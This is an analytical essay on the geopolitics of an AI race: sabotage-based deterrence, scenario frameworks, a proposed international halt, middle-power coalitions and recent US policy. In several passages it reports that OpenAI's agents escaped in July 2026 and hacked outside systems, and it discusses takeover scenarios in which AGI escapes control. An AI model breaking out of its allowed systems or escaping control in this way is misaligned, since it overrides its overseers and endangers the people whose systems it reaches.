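Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a country that abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 1 unit and success is worth 10. If sabotage destroys the investment but does no other harm, the project is worth starting unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, also doubts that an attack would do enough harm to deter a country determined to race.

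Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country that won't stop. That country would have to spend money on defences, and might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened to attack only the riskiest ones. It would also reveal its intentions by pressing on. This is a good argument that sabotage could slow a race, but a weaker one that the threat of sabotage would prevent a race, which Hendrycks and Khoja also expect.

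The RAND critics also doubt that either country could carry out the threat. According to Mazarr, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point instead to fragile chip supply chains and companies that are easy to infiltrate. IAPS mentions a further drawback of physical strikes. China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States could be sure were carrying conventional warheads, so it would have a strong reason to keep to spying and hacking.

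Those options work only while security is poor. IAPS suggests that someone who wants a MAIM standoff to last might prefer that companies not build the strongest possible cyber defences. But a leader needs those defences to keep rivals from stealing its models. If a laboratory becomes impossible to hack, its rival can stop it only by more dangerous means.

### Whether anyone would know when to act

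AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that chips and data centres, the easiest signs of progress to watch, are poor predictors of superintelligence because better algorithms can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, whose makers needed far less computing infrastructure than their American competitors, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch a dozen or more American laboratories, which couldn't easily tell whether the spies were measuring their progress or stealing their technology.

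Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real emergencies were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is about to reach superintelligence. If a spy agency raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 10 per cent of the time when there is no such threat, only about a third of its alarms will be real. A government might order more spying on those odds, but launching missiles would be reckless.

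AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each country expects to be attacked if it seems close to success, so each is tempted to strike first. In Fearon's model, if a country wins 70 per cent of the time when it attacks first and 30 per cent when its rival does, peace is stable only if the two countries' costs of war add up to at least 40 per cent of what is at stake. But Fearon found that even in July 1914 leaders didn't think striking first mattered so much that war was unavoidable. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse.

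The clearest red line Hendrycks and colleagues propose is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. Abecassis objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. They add that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

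A blackout, however, is much easier to recognise than the gradual automation of research. OpenAI's agents already do part of its research unaided, and it is not obvious how large that part should be before China starts sabotaging them. IAPS warns that the leader could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. It also notes that mild sabotage could show the leader where its rival's limit was, but only if the leader knew who had done it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work without identifying the attacker. That may be true of sabotage meant to cause delay, but the leader would find it hard to respond to a warning without knowing who sent it.

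### Whether governments would fear the lead enough to attack

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a decisive advantage is likely while the United States and China are only months apart in AI. Like Abecassis, they also suspect that governments lack the foresight to consider aggressive action. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and that Chinese analysts surely understand this as well as American ones do. A reader of Delaney's post thought rivals would barely notice the danger, because superintelligence would first look like a harmless commercial product and its military uses would grow gradually.

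Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine which conditions would tempt a state to attack. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reads them as concluding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He argues that officials need to understand how powerful AI might become, but that the better they understand it, the more reason they may see to attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might either add to the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

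Experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and work led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Mazarr wrote that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. His account may already be out of date, because the Qiushi essay that took an intelligence explosion seriously appeared later.

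Delaney's IAPS paper divides the case for MAIM into three premises, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader.

| Premise | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | A small lead could grow fast once AI automates research | Nuclear weapons might still protect China | 70 per cent |
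| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | China could not trust American promises | China fears retaliation, or expects to catch up by copying | 60 per cent |
| The United States backs down | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington might think China was bluffing, or move AI work to protected sites | 60 per cent |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The same numbers imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to war. These are one researcher's guesses, and the premises affect one another. China is less likely to attack, for example, if it expects the United States to fight back.

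IAPS also distinguishes whether MAIM will happen from whether it would be good. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might welcome a standoff that forces one, even at some risk of war, but someone who thinks a nuclear winter would be worse than an American monopoly would not.

### Seeking stability without threats

Another approach is to make the leader less threatening to its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja assume this can't be done, and say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest agree that a promise would probably not be enough if a rival were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. The penalty for breaking the promise might look trivial beside the gains from world domination, and later leaders might not share the aims of those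 who made it.

But real rivals are uncertain, so partial reassurance can matter. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. The overall danger is 20 per cent. If the United States could lower the 80 per cent to 40, the danger would fall to 10 per cent, perhaps too low to justify an attack. Patell and Guest add that the commitment may not have to last for ever, because China might catch up.

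One proposed measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. In the version IAPS describes, the model would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build another model without that rule. This would address the commitment problem by limiting what the leader could do later. China would still need a way to check that the rule existed and worked, and Washington may not want to restrict itself so tightly.

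Fearon's work also suggests that a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European states did when they let their rivals make matching gains in territory. In AI, this could mean sharing access to models or chips. Export controls have the opposite effect, since they are meant to widen the gap that a rival fears.

Mazarr proposes a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch AI developments closely, avoid falling decisively behind, and above all make its society and data centres harder to damage. The plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country ever gains a sudden, complete advantage. He expects a series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism and models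 that cause harm by themselves. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is consistent with this view. His plan would be much less reassuring if a rapid intelligence explosion began instead.

Mueller, another of the RAND critics, and David Frelinger propose a related plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond, which makes it safer to wait during a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons that improve quickly. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave later leaders with as many options as possible. They don't aim to win the race or to slow it.

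Protecting data centres is therefore stabilising under the RAND plans but potentially destabilising in Hendrycks and colleagues' account. The RAND plans are better suited to a world where the main danger is a mistaken or opportunistic attack. If the main danger is that a reckless project will lose control of its AI, making that project impossible to stop from outside could be disastrous. Building the defences would also be risky because it takes years, and a rival that feared them would have a reason to strike before they were finished.

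### Whether a larger lead deters attack or invites it

The prospect of a country gaining a decisive advantage gives its rival a reason to attack, but the strength the country already has helps deter that attack. In the earlier example, a rival with an even chance of winning would fight to prevent a decisive advantage if its losses from fighting were below 4 units. If the leader were already strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time, the rival would fight only if those losses were below 1 unit.

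A lead in AI models mostly adds to military strength later, because armed forces need time to turn better models into better weapons. Cyber defence is a partial exception, since a company can use a new model to find and fix its own security flaws almost at once. The current American lead of a few months may be too small for China to fear. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would be more alarming, but wouldn't by itself protect American data centres from missiles. The most dangerous time would come after China had concluded that the lead was becoming decisive and before the United States had fielded the defences its AI made possible.

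The danger of a rival striking first would depend on how the leader behaves as well as how far ahead it is. The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could help each country avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but it gives neither a way to commit to restraint. When the White House speaks of "global dominance" and Trump declares that whoever wins AI wins, they encourage rivals to believe that losing the AI race means losing overall, which is the belief most likely to make them strike first.

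## Choosing a strategy when the future of AI is uncertain

Governments have to decide how much to spend on AI, which chips to sell and what to offer their rivals before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion is possible or whether China will race. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argue in their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that every confident policy depends on hidden assumptions about these questions. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government.

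### Eight possible futures

Three questions about AI, each with two possible answers, give eight possible worlds. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stalls for a long time and AI remains much better at some tasks than at others. The second is whether rivals will find it hard or easy to catch up after a breakthrough. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or planning to copy what others invent.

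| World | AI | Catching up | China | What the United States should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Races | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls as far as possible, talk to China about loss of control |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Doesn't race | Guard the lead, slow down when safety requires it, give allies secure access |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Races | Stay at the frontier, but match each advance with better cyber and biological defences |
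| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Doesn't race | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences; invest in robotics |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Races | Fund research and industry for the long term, adopt AI quickly, keep chip controls |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Doesn't race | Concentrate on safety, medicine and education; choose carefully what to export |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Races | Make AI exports central to foreign policy; publish or license safe models |
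| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Doesn't race | Let expected sales guide investment; become the default supplier abroad |

Some investments help in nearly all of these worlds. Sullivan and Feldman list computing power, electricity, basic research, skilled people, advanced manufacturing and close allies. For example, a power station built for a race to superintelligence can still supply factories if superintelligence is never developed.

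A new Manhattan Project makes sense only in World 1. In World 2 the United States could build superintelligence first without one, in Worlds 3 and 4 rivals would soon copy whatever it built, and in the rest there is no superintelligence to build. Chip controls are valuable in Worlds 1 and 5. In World 3, they achieve almost nothing if catching up is easy because China has good chips of its own, but they still delay it somewhat if it relies on distillation or theft. In World 7 they could even hinder American exports.

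Worlds 1 and 7 call for opposite policies on secrecy. A government that expects World 7 might encourage companies to publish their models' weights, but it could not take the weights back if World 1 arrived instead. If it wrongly expected World 1 and kept models closed, its companies would lose customers but could still publish the weights later. Sullivan and Feldman therefore advise choosing the most likely world as a base case, then asking which policies would also work in other worlds, which are reversible, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.

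Sullivan and Feldman also want the government to assign a probability to each world. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence, a 40 per cent chance that catching up is hard, and a 20 per cent chance that China is racing. If these are independent, World 1 has a probability of only 4 per cent, while Worlds 4 and 8 have 24 per cent each. But they are not independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If an American crash programme raised the chance of a Chinese race to 60 per cent, the probability of World 1 would triple to 12 per cent, so the programme would help create the only world that justifies it. This is a reason to have a plan ready for World 1 without starting to carry it out.

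### What the eight worlds leave out

None of the three questions covers whether people could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage, and suggest adding a question about it once superintelligence is within reach. That may be too late, because the answer determines whether anyone should try to build one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* treats the question of whether developers can control advanced AI as central. Those who hold what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over the rest. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but think its makers will lose control of it. Two strategists who both expect World 1 can therefore disagree about whether to pursue a crash programme or a worldwide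 ban.

The third doctrine, replacement, roughly covers Worlds 5 to 8. Its adherents think AI will take over anything from some to nearly all human work, but will neither end human civilisation nor enable one country to defeat all the others.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, expects neither the United States nor China to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts an "asymmetric" bipolar world in which American companies lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines and factories. By his figures, American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. But he thinks the difference between the two countries' best models is already marginal for tasks such as translation and customer service. He also thinks President Trump made a divided outcome more likely in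 December 2025 by allowing approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

Kahl's forecast depends on leads in different fields staying separate. That is plausible if AI is bounded, since a country with a better chatbot can't necessarily build better robots. But a superintelligence could presumably design better robots and factories, and if rivals couldn't copy it quickly, a lead in models might become a lead in the other fields too.

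The RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) considers how many actors develop AGI. It draws on 26 interviews and uses scenarios chosen for their impact rather than their likelihood.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Democracies lead together | A new cold war between equals | AGI spreads to everyone, including criminals | Both powers sign a treaty and evade it |
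| One dominant developer or group | American supremacy, as in the 1990s | Chinese supremacy | AGI systems escape control and take over | China takes military action to stop falling behind |

Pavel and colleagues say centralisation is crucial in determining the outcome, but every outcome appears in both rows, so other assumptions must matter at least as much. For example, in the scenario where the democracies lead together, defence keeps pace with attack, and wide access to AGI makes society harder to harm. In the American supremacy scenario, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes control of development and restricts access.

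In the scenario of Chinese supremacy, China leads in putting AGI to use, while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States. China doesn't have to invent the best model for this to happen. The scenario also assumes that AGI gives authoritarian rulers the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold. This last assumption is doubtful, because a ruler who insists on a loyal AI might end up with one that flatters.

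### National dominance and managed rivalry

The table applies the same three tests to four broad strategies.

| Strategy | What it assumes | How it could fail | Cost if transformative AI never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National dominance | A lead will last, bring power and stay under control | The rival copies, attacks or races harder, or the leader loses control | Wasted chips and worse relations with China |
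| Competition with limited cooperation | AI advances slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up | A sudden breakthrough, or a quarrel that ends the talks | Some lost chip sales |
| A verified international halt | Governments come to fear AI more than they fear each other | Secret projects, or methods that need few chips | Years of ordinary improvements in AI |
| A coalition of middle powers | Its members control something the two leaders need | Members make separate deals | Duplicate data centres and models |

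The risk of war is probably a greater downside of a failed bid for dominance than the expense. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American output, which would be roughly $125 billion a year today. American companies already spend more than that on data centres. On the risk of war, Pavel and colleagues compare a China cut off from advanced chips to Japan in 1941, whose leaders preferred war to decline under American sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, the United States would have taken this risk without gaining the dominance it sought.

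According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, advocates of dominance who want a coalition of democracies to prevail generally don't confidently predict that it will. They argue that the effort is necessary to improve its chances. Their strategy therefore also needs a plan in case the coalition comes second.

Sullivan prefers competition with limited cooperation. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the later Biden years as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition", and said he thought this approach could survive the arrival of very powerful AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful but easy to make, since neither government wanted to give AI that decision.

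In Worlds 5 to 8, this approach has few drawbacks and gives both governments years to build trust. It would be much harder in World 1, where the United States would want both the tightest possible chip controls and China's agreement on safety. Ding expects the controls to undermine that agreement. Sullivan and Feldman consider a deal on mutual restraint possible in World 1 but expect it to be fragile.

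### A verified international halt

Researchers at MIRI have drafted the most detailed plan for stopping. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that could halt the most dangerous AI development for decades. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about four times as many.
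- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

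The limit on chips supports the limits on training. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored chips would need a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in three days what would take them two years today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, though they consider that normally a bad idea.

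Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips to check whether data centres were running permitted models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest illegal research. Governments would interview the researchers capable of such work, probably numbering in the thousands or tens of thousands. Catching a secret researcher would still be much harder than finding a secret data centre, which needs a building and a large power supply.

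Timing is a more immediate problem. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained AI that could do much of AI research. They warn that after that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. That point may already have passed if METR is right about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work. A treaty also could not recall published weights, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

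The agreement could also fail through cheating. In one RAND scenario, an AI accident frightens both powers into signing a treaty, but verification is patchy and both secretly keep developing AI. The treaty still slows development significantly, so an imperfect halt might allow more time for safety research. A treaty would be worse than no treaty if one side obeyed it while the other secretly reached superintelligence.

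If superintelligence is impossible, the halt would give up ordinary progress to prevent something that could not happen. If better general-purpose models would have raised annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent, the economy after 20 years of the halt would be about 9 per cent smaller than without it. Nobody would discover the mistake by trying to build superintelligence, because the agreement forbids it. Scher and colleagues also admit that their plan would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that governments could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the risk of human extinction at around 10 per cent.

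They concede that governments lack the political will for the full agreement and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These first steps would have little downside in any of the eight worlds, and a government that prefers managed rivalry could take them too.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries other than the United States and China have to plan for a contest they can't expect to win alone. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, sees power concentrating in those two countries. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, he argues that a country has sovereignty in AI only if it can design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced systems itself, not just build applications on someone else's.

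In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest measuring sovereignty partly by the share of a country's AI compute that it controls. A country with two units of compute at home and eight rented abroad would score 20 per cent. If it rented 20 more, its total compute would triple, but its score would fall to about 7 per cent. They compare relying on rented compute to flying an air force from another country's airfields, since the owner can withdraw access. Building everything at home is enormously expensive, and having plenty of chips doesn't help a country that lacks electricity, water or skilled workers.

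Pooling resources would help. Kahl's figures imply that companies that are neither American nor Chinese have about 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a coalition that controlled half of that share would roughly match China. But American companies design most of the best chips, and the US government could restrict their supply.

Middle powers also have some leverage. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States can't keep chips from its adversaries without help from allies, because no single country controls the supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could ask for guaranteed access to the best models, or a say in safety rules, in return for enforcing export controls. Staying united would be difficult, because Washington could offer any one of them better terms, and all three rely on American military protection.

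In worlds where catching up is easy, middle powers can download a good open model and spend their money on using it. In Worlds 1 and 2, they would need to bargain early, because a country with superintelligence might soon learn to make the scarce machines itself. If transformative AI never comes, they will have paid for some data centres that duplicate American ones, but they will depend less on foreign suppliers for ordinary services.

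### Where American policy fits

The Trump administration talks about dominance, but many of its policies suit a world of bounded AI. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the 2025 plan and describes its goals as near-term and conceivably achievable by the federal government. The plan includes no new Manhattan Project, which, like the H200 sales, suggests that officials don't expect World 1.

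Export promotion suits Worlds 7 and 8 best. American officials offered allies "sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that the government also planned to send Peace Corps volunteers to help countries use American AI. A country that buys American chips and models may gain a lot from them, but by Clancy and Naugle's measure it becomes sovereign only to the extent it controls them.

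The administration relies mainly on the companies for safety. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that the agreement provides for four layers of controls and auditing and refers vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

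The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
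| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible response to the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

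Officials think the accord is stronger than it looks because, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, they expect outside audits and reports to company boards to have serious consequences under securities law. Investors might sue, for example, if a company hid from them a serious danger that an audit had found. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but it mainly protects shareholders, who may accept risks that the public would not. On the day of the signing, Basu reports, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A new internal team won't prevent a repetition unless someone has the power and the will to act on its warnings.

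None of the commitments requires a company to slow down, and Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi that "we need to win". The safety channel agreed in September adds a little cooperation with China, which moves the administration's policy slightly towards managed rivalry. If World 1 arrived, Congress could replace the accord with binding rules, but the government couldn't take back chips it had already let China buy.
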